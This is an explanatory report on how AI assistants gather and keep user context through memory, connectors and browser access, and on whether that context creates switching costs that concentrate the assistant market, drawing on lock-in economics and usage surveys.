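# User context in AI assistants: does it give a few developers lasting power?

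## What is user context, and how do AI assistants collect it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are general-purpose tools that answer questions and carry out tasks. The first assistants kept no information between conversations. Today's assistants store information about their users and, with permission, read their email, open their files and operate their web browsers. *User context* means all the information about a user that an assistant stores or can access: past conversations, stored memories, files, email, calendar, browsing, and whatever the assistant has inferred from these. Context improves an assistant's answers. It may also make the assistant hard to leave, so it matters for competition policy as well as for privacy.

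### One working day

Ruth, an invented user, manages projects at a small engineering firm. She uses ChatGPT with memory switched on and her Gmail account connected. At nine she asks which messages need a reply today. ChatGPT searches the inbox, finds a client's request to move a deadline and a hotel confirmation for Lisbon, and drafts a reply to the client.

After lunch she asks it to register her for a trade fair. OpenAI lets ChatGPT work in a user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in, and fill out forms. ChatGPT enters her name, employer and address, and selects the vegetarian lunch because she once mentioned that she doesn't eat meat. Later she uploads last quarter's figures and gets a draft report for her boss. The draft is too long, so she asks for short bullet points, which he prefers.

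By evening the assistant has picked up:

- the client's name, the old deadline and the new one
- her travel dates and her hotel
- her address and the trade fair she will attend
- the firm's quarterly figures
- her boss's taste in reports
- a guess that the project is running late

Ruth *supplied* the figures and the remark about bullet points. ChatGPT *observed* the deadline and the hotel booking while it worked in her inbox, and *inferred* from the client's email that the project was late.

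Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the data users provide, such as prompts, files, feedback and instructions, separately from the data Google collects during use, including the contents of connected apps, device data and location. It has no separate list for inferred data. Google puts "personalised insights" in the second list, among the things Gemini generates, next to images and code.

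Inferred data deserves more attention, partly because it is often wrong. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how Gemini uses personal data, gives two examples. Gemini might infer that someone is a heavy metal fan from a receipt for concert tickets that were a present for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Users can correct such mistakes, though Gemini sometimes fails to apply the correction.

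### How context reaches the model

Software around an assistant's language model finds text about Ruth and places it alongside her question. The model reads the two together, so it can use her details without being trained on them. The model's context window, which holds this text, is limited. Venkatachary puts the window of Gemini 3 at one million tokens (words or pieces of words) and notes that one person's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude.

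The software has to choose which pieces of a user's data to send to the model, a step Google calls context packing. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on her next trip, Gemini searches her recent email for the booking and looks up past restaurant reservations to see what she likes. It can also draw on old chats, Search queries and YouTube history. For a general question, Gemini skips most of this searching because it takes time.

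Retrieval of this kind matters because an assistant gains little from a large archive if it can't find the right email in it.

### Memory

Memory is the part of user context that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. Its simplest form is a saved fact. Ruth can ask ChatGPT to remember that she is vegetarian, or ChatGPT can save the detail unprompted. As *Memory in ChatGPT* explains, OpenAI stores these facts separately from the chats they came from.

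Claude similarly saves memory as a set of topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so if a user mentions a new deadline in one chat, Claude already has it in the next. This memory is on by default for individual accounts. Anthropic keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of it unless the user opts in, and Claude never saves government ID or financial account numbers, even on request.

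Assistants can also search old chats. Claude does so through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a store of text and gives them to the model along with the question. If a subscriber asks what she decided about Lisbon, for example, Claude searches her old chats, and the search appears in the conversation. ChatGPT's lookups are less predictable because it consults past context when that seems likely to improve a reply. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on the past context ChatGPT can reference.

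The third form of memory is a profile that the assistant writes itself. ChatGPT's newer memory system continually updates a summary of the user, and Gemini has an editable summary that users can see by asking what it knows about them. Microsoft says Copilot recalls a user's communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks. Users can inspect these profiles, but they are not the whole record. OpenAI says its summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use.

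The systems differ most in how they handle deletion. For work accounts, Microsoft keeps Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, and the rules for saved facts differ from those for details inferred from chats.

| Assistant | When the user deletes a chat | When the user switches the feature off | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A saved memory made from the chat can remain | Details drawn from old chats go within 30 days; saved memories and the chats remain | OpenAI |
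| Claude | Memory entries made from the chat remain | Pausing keeps all entries; resetting deletes them for good | Anthropic |
| Gemini | Gemini stops personalising from that chat; copies that human reviewers saw remain for up to three years | With "Keep activity" off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours | Google |
| Copilot (work accounts) | Saved memories remain; inferred details go within seven days, once every chat that contained them is gone | Saved memories remain; inferred details go after 30 days | Microsoft |

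Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit instead.

### Files and standing instructions

Users provide some context deliberately. In standing instructions, they tell an assistant what to know about them and how to answer, such as "write in British English" or "assume I'm an engineer." These instructions apply across conversations, so the assistant doesn't have to work out the preferences again. Google keeps such instructions until the user deletes them.

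Uploaded files are larger, and the assistant uses them when they are relevant to a request. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, when Ruth adds her spreadsheet through the Mac app, the company stores it in the cloud and links it to her account. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files in its Library, so a document she uploaded for one report may affect an answer months later. Claude separates tasks more. Each of its projects has its own memory, and a search inside one project doesn't cover the others.

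### Connectors

A connector is a link, authorised by the user, through which an assistant reads or acts in another service. Microsoft described the process for the version of Copilot that preceded its August 2026 app, and the steps are much the same elsewhere:

1. The user picks a service, such as Gmail, from a list in the assistant.
2. The assistant sends her to that service, where she chooses an account and approves access to particular kinds of data.
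3. When she asks about her email, the assistant sends a search request to Gmail, which runs it under her existing permissions.
4. Gmail returns the matching messages, the model reads them, and the answer appears in the chat.

Copilot did not keep a separate copy of the inbox under this arrangement. Its answers, including anything they quoted, stayed in the chat history until the user deleted the conversation.

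OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. An ordinary connection does not create a synced index of the person's account, though a company administrator can have Google Drive indexed in advance. If memory is on, ChatGPT may use eligible information from connected Google apps to personalise later answers. It can also watch for new mail and start a task when a message with a certain sender or subject arrives.

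Assistants can also share user context with connected apps. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists approximate location, existing memories and parts of the conversation among the data these apps may receive.

Gemini can connect to a user's Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace only while the "Keep activity" setting is on. This setting saves the user's chats with Gemini and allows Google to train models on them.

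### Browsers and phones

Many things people do online have no connector, but an assistant that can operate the browser doesn't need one. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that lets OpenAI's Codex agent use the sites where a person is signed in. At installation, Chrome asks for broad permissions, including permission to read and change all data on all websites. Codex adds narrower limits. By default it asks before using each new site, and it must ask every time before it uses the browsing history. OpenAI doesn't store a complete log of what happens in the browser, only the material that enters the task, such as page text that Codex read and screenshots that it took.

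OpenAI used to go further in its own browser, Atlas, where an optional feature built lasting "browser memories" from the pages users visited. OpenAI summarised the pages on its servers, deleted their contents straight afterwards, used the summaries to update the memories, and deleted the summaries within seven days. The company scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser, as *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced.

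Google can collect context directly from its own browser. Gemini in Chrome receives the address and content of the current tab and any other tabs the user shares, and it can search the user's browsing history when asked to find a page. Microsoft lets US users import their cookies, history, payment details and passwords from its Edge browser into the Copilot app.

A phone's operating system can give an assistant the most access to user context, because every app runs on it. On Android, the mobile Gemini app can use call and message logs, contacts, the list of installed apps and the contents of the screen, depending on which permissions the user grants. It can also tap through certain apps by itself to order food or book a taxi. It takes screenshots while doing this, and if "Keep activity" is on, human reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services.

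Apple (2026) chose a different design for Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant it announced in June. Siri looks up what it needs in an index on the device, which covers messages, email, photos and outside apps whose developers take part. It combines this with what is on the screen and answers on the device or through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers. Apple says that these servers don't store personal data or make it accessible to Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. But if users opt in to help improve Siri, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that Apple collects what they say and their conversation history, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour.

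OpenAI has tried something similar on the Mac without owning the operating system. According to IT Brief New Zealand, ChatGPT's Computer History keeps temporary records of activity for up to 48 hours and turns them into memory files. The memory files stay on the user's computer as unencrypted plain text until the user deletes them.

### What stays when permission ends

If Ruth disconnects Gmail on Friday, ChatGPT can no longer read new mail or any old mail that it hadn't already looked up. But disconnecting the app doesn't delete the chats in which ChatGPT quoted her messages, or the memories that it formed from them.

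Stored context lasts until someone deletes it, while reachable context lasts only as long as the assistant has permission to access it. As people use an assistant, some reachable context becomes stored context. Some of it also becomes training data. Venkatachary writes that Google doesn't train Gemini directly on a person's Gmail inbox or photo library, but does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to produce an answer. OpenAI also says it doesn't train directly on data from connected Google apps, with exceptions that include material repeated in ChatGPT's replies. Users can switch that training off.

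Most of Ruth's email never reaches the assistant's developer, though. A year of her chats gives the developer a rough outline of her working life, while her email provider has the full archive of her messages.

### Owners and guests

Google, Microsoft and Apple already run the services where much of this context originates. According to Google, it can give Gemini a person's data from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps, Search and YouTube. Microsoft has built Copilot into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Unless a user objects, her activity on Bing, Edge and MSN can also shape her Copilot answers, and her Copilot activity can shape what those services show her. OpenAI and Anthropic own no widely used inbox or phone system, so they have to ask for access to this kind of data.

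An assistant that requests context from another company's product has to accept that company's terms. In a company that uses Google Workspace, ChatGPT can only do what the administrator has approved in Google's settings, and any other action produces an error. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* sets stricter terms. When someone uses ChatGPT through an Apple device without a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may not train on the request and may store it only if the law requires it. If they sign in, OpenAI's own policies apply and OpenAI may log the exchange. On Android, Google has reserved some functions for Gemini.

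Companies that own the apps holding a user's data can also prepare context in advance, which an outside assistant would struggle to match. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice to administrators, describes a feature that summarises an employee's emails, chats and meeting transcripts into a running memory before the employee asks anything. An assistant that searches the inbox only on request has to start from the search results each time.

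The division isn't always clear. Google leaves the connections behind Gemini's personalised answers off until the user turns them on, so it also needs permission, though only from the user. Microsoft owns Outlook but depends on Google for access to Gmail. A company can also control the context without building the best model, as Apple may be doing. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest Siri model derives from a version of Gemini, which Apple licenses for about $1 billion a year.

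Suppose Ruth wants to try another assistant. Her *switching cost* is the time, money or quality of service she loses by moving to a rival. She may never consider this cost, because her phone came with a *default*, the product that a device, browser or app uses unless the user changes it. *Data portability* is the ability to take her data from one service and use it in another. It would save her from explaining her job again, and Anthropic already has an experimental tool for importing memories. *Interoperability* is the ability of a rival's product to work with a system's functions and data while the user stays on that system. It would let Ruth change assistants and keep her phone and inbox.

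The company's record of Ruth gives it lasting power if she would keep using its assistant even after a rival built a better one, and if enough people like her would do the same to keep that rival small.

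## How could accumulated context keep users from leaving?

Economists have studied customers in Ruth's position since the 1980s, mostly at banks, airlines and software companies. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to investments that are specific to one seller and that a buyer would have to repeat with another. Ruth has spent months telling ChatGPT about her job, correcting its guesses and connecting her accounts, and none of this would carry over to a rival assistant.

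Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which arise once per seller, from transactional costs, which arise every time a customer switches. Rebuilding Ruth's context is mostly a learning cost. If she leaves for Claude and returns a year later, ChatGPT will still have her old memories unless she deleted them. So she risks little by trying a rival, but she can also easily go back.

Ruth has learned things too, such as how to word a request to get a short draft. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a similar effect for companies that adapt a developer's model to their own products. Experience with one model makes it cheaper to adapt that model again. That experience doesn't carry over to a newcomer's model, so the newcomer finds it harder to win the customer, even when there is no contract or exit fee.

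### Cheap at first, expensive later

Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has one customer, two identical sellers and two periods, and the sellers can't commit to future prices. As an invented example, say serving the customer costs $10 per period and switching would cost her $4. Her current seller can charge just under $14 in the second period, because switching to a rival that charges $10 would cost her $14 in total. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for her in the first period until the price falls to $6. In general, if serving her costs *c* per period and switching costs her *s*, she pays *c − s* in the first period and *c + s* in the second.

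Over the two periods she pays $20, which is what it costs to serve her, so the switching cost hasn't hurt her. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, doubts that customers in real markets do this well. Sellers may spend the expected profit on marketing rather than on low prices. They may also stop competing for each other's established customers, which lets every seller charge more. Most theoretical models find that switching costs raise profits, and the few laboratory experiments suggest the same, but Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

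Researchers rarely observe switching costs directly. Farrell and Klemperer cite Shum's 1999 analysis of breakfast cereal purchases, which estimated the average implicit cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. A new cereal requires no setup, so the figure presumably includes a good deal of habit and taste. Any estimate for assistants based on who stays and who leaves will also include habit and taste.

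A free assistant looks a lot like the first-period bargain, since the developer pays to serve people it hopes to earn from later. It could do so without raising the price because, as Farrell and Klemperer note, sellers can equally exploit captive customers through low quality. A developer could give its established users a model that is cheaper to run, tighter usage limits or more advertising, and users would tolerate more of this if they had more to lose by leaving.

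Switching costs don't guarantee lasting dominance. If a seller has to charge old and new customers the same price, a large one gains more from keeping that price high than from cutting it to attract newcomers. Smaller rivals can then undercut it and win first-time buyers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, which tends to shrink large market shares. Rivals will have a harder time once most people who want an assistant already have one, because they will then need to win over other firms' customers.

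### Learning about one user and learning from all of them

Google Maps predicts traffic better as more people drive with it, and every driver benefits. A Nest thermostat learns when one household likes its rooms warm, but this doesn't improve other households' thermostats. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call the traffic case across-user learning and the thermostat case within-user learning.

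Assistants learn both within and across users. What ChatGPT learns about one user, such as that her boss prefers bullet points, helps only her. When a developer trains its next model on millions of conversations, the improvement reaches everyone, including new users. *Is knowledge power?* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) explains that within-user learning makes existing customers less likely to leave but gives a firm no advantage in attracting new ones. Someone who has never used an assistant has no context to lose. Google is a partial exception, because it may have years of a person's email before she first opens Gemini.

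Companies can accumulate context as well. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) writes that ChatGPT Enterprise improves as a company's employees use it, without passing what it learns to the general model. He asks how easily such a company could switch to Claude, and whether a portability rule should cover the provider's data as well as the customer's.

Hagiu and Wright's model shows how much protection each kind of learning gives. An established firm and a newcomer compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. Each product has a stand-alone value, plus a value from learning that grows with use up to some maximum. Under within-user learning, each firm can also set a separate price for each customer according to her history. The newcomer wins a customer when:

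*newcomer's stand-alone advantage ≥ established firm's learning value − newcomer's learning value*

Each learning value here is a discounted average over all future periods, assuming the firm keeps the customer from now on. The newcomer's value therefore includes what it will learn. If both products would eventually know Ruth equally well, the established firm's only advantage is its head start, which matters little to a customer who looks far ahead.

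The condition is the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more when the learning is across users. In the within-user case, a far-sighted customer realises that each purchase from the leading firm makes the other firm's next offer less attractive to her, so she wants a lower price today as compensation. With across-user learning, her choice is too small to affect either firm, so she has no reason to ask for a discount. This difference disappears if customers are short-sighted. Few people choosing an assistant are likely to think about how hard it will be to leave in two years, so context may be worth more to developers than the model implies when it assumes far-sighted customers.

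Combining the two kinds of learning creates a coordination problem. If Ruth expects to be stuck with her choice, she should pick the assistant she thinks everyone else will pick, because it will improve fastest. Users could then all stay with an established product because each expects the others to stay, even if a newcomer would serve them better. Hagiu and Wright think that Google Search benefits from this effect, although trying Bing costs nothing. But in *Data-enabled learning* (2021), they also suspect that most consumers don't reason this way, because they can't see how other people's use improves a product. This short-sightedness weakens the coordination problem but strengthens the developer's hold on each user.

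### When does a user move?

A user moves when the rival's quality advantage, added up over the period she considers, exceeds the value of the context she loses plus the cost of setting up:

*monthly advantage × number of months > context lost + set-up cost*

In this invented example, Ruth would pay $10 a month more for an assistant that knows her than for the same assistant without memory. If she switches, the new assistant takes five months to relearn her context. She loses $10 of value in the first month, then $8, $6, $4 and $2, for a total of $30. Reconnecting her accounts and rewriting her instructions also takes time she values at $10.

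Suppose that, leaving context aside, a rival assistant is worth $3 a month more to Ruth than the one she uses. Switching would gain her $36 over a year but cost her $40, including $30 in lost context, so she stays with the worse product. If 60% of her context could be transferred, she would lose only $12 of it. Moving would then cost her $22 in total, so she would switch.

| | No context transfers | 60% transfers |
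|---|---|---|
| Context lost | $30 | $12 |
| Set-up | $10 | $10 |
| Total cost of moving | $40 | $22 |
| Gain over a year from a rival better by $3 a month | $36 | $36 |
| Outcome | Ruth stays, by $4 | Ruth moves, by $14 |
| Room to raise the price against this rival | $0.33 a month | None: the incumbent must cut its price by $1.17 a month to keep her |
| Room to raise the price against an equally good rival | $3.33 a month | $1.83 a month |

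The incumbent could use the same margin to lower its quality. If no context transfers, its product can be worth up to $3.33 a month less to Ruth than the rival's before she leaves. In this example it is already worth $3 less, so its value to her could fall by another 33 cents a month.

The monthly pattern is less favourable to the rival than the yearly total. In her first month with the new assistant, Ruth gains $3 of quality and loses $10 of context, so the better product seems $7 worse, not counting the set-up. The new assistant is worth more to her than the old one only from the fifth month, so a free one-month trial would discourage her from switching. If 60% of her context transferred, the new assistant would be behind by $1 in the first month and 20 cents in the second, and ahead from the third.

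Ruth's choice also depends on how far ahead she looks. At $3 a month she needs just over 13 months to recover $40, so she would switch if she looked 14 months ahead. The rival could also persuade her to switch with a discount of slightly more than $4 over the year, which would be a good investment if she then built up a new history that made her reluctant to leave.

The $30 depends on how valuable Ruth's context is and how quickly a rival can relearn it. The size of the archive matters only if it affects one of these. Hagiu and Wright's example of fast learning is the smart thermostat, which learns a household's preferences so quickly that Nest, the first company to sell one, now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. Connectors should speed up relearning for assistants. Once Ruth connects Gmail to the new assistant, it can search the same inbox as the old one, and only the stored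 context is missing. Relearning will take longer if she is reluctant to tell a second company as much as she told the first.

Making context portable could hurt users. Hagiu and Wright model a policy that forces the established firm to share its data with a newcomer. Customers benefit once the newcomer has the data. Until then, a newcomer that expects to get the data for free has less reason to attract customers with low prices. Customers lose overall if the newcomer's product is good enough that it would otherwise have offered large discounts, but not good enough to win without the data. The range of newcomer quality where this happens is wider for within-user learning, where a product uses each customer's data to improve for that same customer.

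The warning applies less to a tool that moves context at the user's request. In the model, the newcomer can receive the data without winning the customer, whereas a rival assistant gets Ruth's context only if she chooses to bring it, so it still has to compete for her. The tool is more likely to make introductory offers less generous. In the two-period model, a lower switching cost raises the first price and lowers the second, and developers that expect to earn less from captive users may offer less for free.

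### Is memory a stronger kind of lock-in?

Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls AI memory "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created", stronger than what keeps companies with their business software. He argues that an assistant's value grows faster than the amount it remembers, because it can combine memories. For example, an assistant that knows about Ruth's hotel booking and her diet can make a restaurant suggestion that it couldn't make from either fact alone. He calls this Network Effect 2.0 and compares it to Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between its users. He also expects users to become so attached that leaving would feel like losing part of their own mind.

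Brcic's essay is conceptual and measures none of this. His main personal evidence is that, for complex tasks, he preferred the assistant he had the longest history with. The comparison with Metcalfe's law also assumes that most combinations of memories are useful, but Ruth's diet, for example, has nothing to do with her client's deadline. It is at least as plausible that the first fifty facts about a person help a great deal and the next thousand help very little.

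The name is also misleading, because Brcic describes what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning, which creates a switching cost but no network effect. An assistant's deep memory of Ruth doesn't attract her colleague, so memory alone wouldn't produce the winner-take-all market that Brcic predicts. That would also require across-user learning, control of the phone or the inbox, or an early lead that switching costs then preserve. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) claims more cautiously that memory contributes to concentration and that strong portability rights weaken the effect.

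His psychological argument is harder to dismiss. Farrell and Klemperer accept that switching costs can be psychological, and someone who confides in an assistant may value the shared history for its own sake. This would raise the $10 a month in the example. If the user values the particular assistant rather than the facts it knows, it might also be that no import could make up for losing it.

### Could AI agents do the moving?

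In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect most switching costs to fall towards zero as the work of switching gets cheaper. They argue that people stay with a bank or a payroll provider largely to avoid the work of transferring records, updating payments and checking that everything works. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can do this work, and the results are easy to check. An agent could even run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable.

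In Ruth's case, an agent would remove the $10 set-up cost. Moving would then cost her $30 in lost context against a gain of $36, so she would leave even though none of her context transferred. But her total cost was already close to the gain. If her context were worth $15 a month instead of $10, she would lose $45 of it by moving, and she would stay even if set-up were free.

Catalini and colleagues make an exception for this kind of loss. They think lock-in will last where counterparties refuse to move, or where a firm has proprietary context that customers can't export, such as a history of interactions that trains a better model. Nobody else has to move when Ruth changes her personal assistant, so her lock-in depends on how much of her context an agent can copy. An agent could read her old chats, ask ChatGPT to list its memories of her and write a handover note for the new assistant, but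 it couldn't copy the details that ChatGPT uses and leaves out of its visible summary.

Their broader theory suggests a further limit. They hold that as machines do tasks more cheaply, people's capacity to check the results becomes the scarce resource. Ruth can see at a glance whether her calendar has moved, but she may not discover for weeks that the new assistant has misunderstood how she deals with a difficult client.

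The old developer could also try to block the agent. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to try this through rate limits and terms of service, but think such rules will be hard to enforce because an agent can click and scroll like a person. Much then depends on whether the law treats the agent as the user or as unwanted automation. Agents also make it easier to use several services at once, so Ruth might add a second assistant without leaving the first. About 43% of US users already divide their tasks among assistants, according to Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Each assistant then has only part of the user's context, so she loses less by dropping either one.

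The argument is strong on set-up costs, and it turns the dispute about memory into a narrower one about what users can export.

### Would a better model outweigh lost memory?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users rate AI chat tools, concludes that switching costs are negligible because a user can open another browser tab, and that no company can rely on lock-in. But opening a tab only lets her try a rival assistant, which lacks the context her current one has accumulated. The study also found that the leading assistants satisfy their users about equally. If so, users have little reason to switch, and their behaviour can't show whether context would keep them from leaving.

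*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat and context history among the switching costs that protect US developers, along with technical configuration and links to other applications. It cites an estimate that moving usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. Switching costs could explain why customers pass up those savings, but so could doubts about quality or security. The paper nonetheless concludes that customers move when the difference in price and performance is large enough.

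This agrees with the switching condition, under which Ruth always leaves if the quality gap is large enough. The dispute is about whether rivals can achieve such a gap and keep it. General progress doesn't help a rival if all the models improve together. A short lead doesn't help much either. If Ruth expects ChatGPT to catch up within four months, the rival would have to be worth over $10 a month more to her to make up for the $40 she loses by switching. When developers keep overtaking one another, a sensible user with a long history may wait instead of switching.

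According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), switching can become harder even while the price of running a model falls. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, make it easier to replace one model with another. But persistent memory makes it harder, as does caching, where a provider stores a processed form of earlier text so that it doesn't have to process the text again. As models become interchangeable, a developer may earn more of its profit from the context it has stored.

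Better models could also make old context less important by learning about a user faster. Hagiu and Wright describe how this happened in speech recognition. Users once had to train programs such as Dragon to understand their voices, and the software improved the longer the same person used it. Then companies trained systems on large collections of other people's speech. These systems understood a new speaker with little or no practice, so individual training lost most of its value.

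An assistant's model might similarly learn Ruth's taste in reports from two examples instead of twenty. But her client's history is harder to predict from other clients than her voice is from other people's, and a model can't learn from general training what she promised the client in March. A more capable model may also make better use of a long record, so the context would become more valuable but take less time to relearn. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

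### Does old context go stale?

Hagiu and Wright point out that data gives no lasting lead if it quickly becomes irrelevant. Ruth's hotel booking is useless once she is home from Lisbon, while her boss's preference for bullet points matters until one of them changes jobs. Some old context does harm, as in Google's example of an anniversary suggestion after a separation.

When context goes out of date, rivals benefit because both assistants have to learn the new facts as they arise. Suppose half of the $10 comes from current matters that a new assistant learns as fast as the old one. The old assistant's head start then covers only the other half, and Ruth loses $15 instead of $30 by moving. Set-up brings the total cost to $25, so she switches to the rival that is better by $3 a month.

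Durable context may still be worth more than its share of the archive suggests. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about edge cases, rare situations in which an error does serious harm. A medicine that once made someone ill, or an unusual clause in an old contract, may come up once in three years and matter a great deal then. A new assistant would also take longest to learn such facts, because they seldom come up in conversation. But many of them would fit on a single page that the user could copy to the new assistant, if she remembered to include them.

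### What evidence would decide?

Brcic suggests measuring how much productivity a person loses by switching, how long the new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one, and how many users stay when an assistant has memory and when it doesn't. A researcher could recruit long-time users of one assistant and move them all to the same rival, importing the old context for a randomly chosen half. If the other half caught up within days, memory would be a weak barrier to switching. If they were still behind after six months, and those with the longest histories were furthest behind, the result would strongly support Brcic's view.

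A developer could test whether memory keeps users from leaving by switching it on for a random selection of new users and waiting until a rival released a clearly better or cheaper product. If the users with memory left less often, the difference would show how much memory did to keep them. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't show this, because people who like ChatGPT use it more, build up more context and stay longer, even if the context has no effect on their staying. Deleting old memories for a random group, with their consent, would show how quickly context stops being useful.

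Researchers could test Catalini and colleagues' prediction by having an agent carry out the whole move and then measuring any loss in quality that remains for users. That loss would come from the context that an agent can't export. Some people might refuse to move even if the transfer were free, automatic and complete. Context wouldn't explain their refusal, which would more likely come from inattention or habit.

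Pricing would give the most direct evidence. If context deters users from leaving as much as Brcic believes, a developer should be able to raise prices or reduce quality more for users with long histories than for comparable users without them, and not lose a larger share of the users with long histories.

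## Is the assistant market concentrated, and do users move around in it?

If context keeps users from leaving, most people should use one of a few assistants and rarely switch. Surveys, app measurements and payment records can test both predictions, but none of them shows how much context a user has built up.

In June 2026 Zou used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to survey 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the past month. Zou asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, such as coding, finding information and getting personal advice. A person's *primary* assistant is the one that handles most of their tasks. Zou works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in the assistant market.

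People on an online panel differ from AI users in general, so Zou weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users, which she estimated from Pew Research Center adoption rates and census data. Weighting to all American adults instead would have lowered ChatGPT's share as primary assistant from 58% to 52% and raised Gemini's from 25% to 31%.

| Assistant | Know of it | Used it in the past month | Primary assistant |
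|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |

Almost as many people use Gemini as ChatGPT, but more than twice as many rely mainly on ChatGPT as on Gemini. People's main assistant also varies by task. Among people who use assistants for coding, 33% rely mainly on Claude, compared with 39% on ChatGPT and 15% on Gemini.

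Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Zou's primary shares give a score of about 4,100. Under the US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with a score above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

### Users, sessions and minutes

ChatGPT's lead looks smaller in a count of users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) estimates how many different people use each assistant, by app or website, and finds that ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. At the end of May it was 46.4%, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). These three shares alone still give a concentration score of about 3,000.

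ChatGPT's lead is much larger in sessions than in users. Graphite estimates that it had more than 81% of sessions across the websites and apps of six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Its users also spend more time with it, averaging about 215 minutes a month, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini, according to Sensor Tower data in *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). Sessions and minutes are better measures of user context than the number of users, because someone who opens an assistant once a month leaves little context behind. By these measures, user context is more concentrated than users are.

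All the large assistants are still growing. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and an OpenAI product lead gave a figure of 1.2 billion in early November, according to the research firm Sacra. Gemini grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to 1 billion in August 2026 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*). Weekly and monthly counts can't be compared directly, since a monthly count includes people who use an assistant only once or twice a month.

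ChatGPT's share of users therefore fell while its number of users rose. Its rivals gained share mainly by adding users faster, which they could do without persuading many people to give up ChatGPT. This growth is weak evidence about lock-in, because first-time users have no context to lose. Later figures may be more informative, because Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief based on phone data, found in July that the growth of chatbot apps had slowed for five months in a row.

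### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

*Multihoming* means regularly using more than one competing service. Estimates of how common it is range from 14% to 82%, mostly because researchers define it differently.

Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% named different primary assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that 82% of its respondents had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, but it recruited largely from technology forums on Reddit, and about 80% of its respondents used AI daily. Apptopia, which counted an app only if a person opened it at least five times in a month, found that 86% of American chatbot app users used one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. *Dream machine* (2026), a report on AI in the creative industries, gives an earlier figure for paid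 use, with 9% of consumers holding more than one subscription.

| What counts as using a second assistant | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Used two or more in six months (keen users) | 82% | *Beyond Benchmarks* |
| Has tried a second one | about 80% | Zou |
| Relies on different ones for different tasks | about 43% | Zou |
| Opens two or more apps at least five times a month | 14% | Apptopia |
| Pays for more than one | 9% | *Dream machine* |

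Apptopia's data leave out websites, so they miss people who use ChatGPT on their phones and Claude in a browser at work. Zou's 43% is probably too high, because it includes people who use a second assistant for one kind of task they rarely do. Regular multihoming among American users is likely between the two figures. Most people have tried a rival, but most still do nearly everything with one assistant.

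Apptopia also compared the time people spent in an assistant app, per day of use, in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT spent more time in Claude afterwards, and Grok users who downloaded either ChatGPT or Claude spent more time in Grok. Only ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude cut back, spending 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

This is weaker evidence of loyalty to the old app than it appears, because the average includes only people who open the app on a given day and leaves out anyone who has abandoned it. If the least interested users left, average time could rise even as the app lost users. People may also download a second assistant when they have more work than usual, which would raise their use of both.

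### What users would pay for

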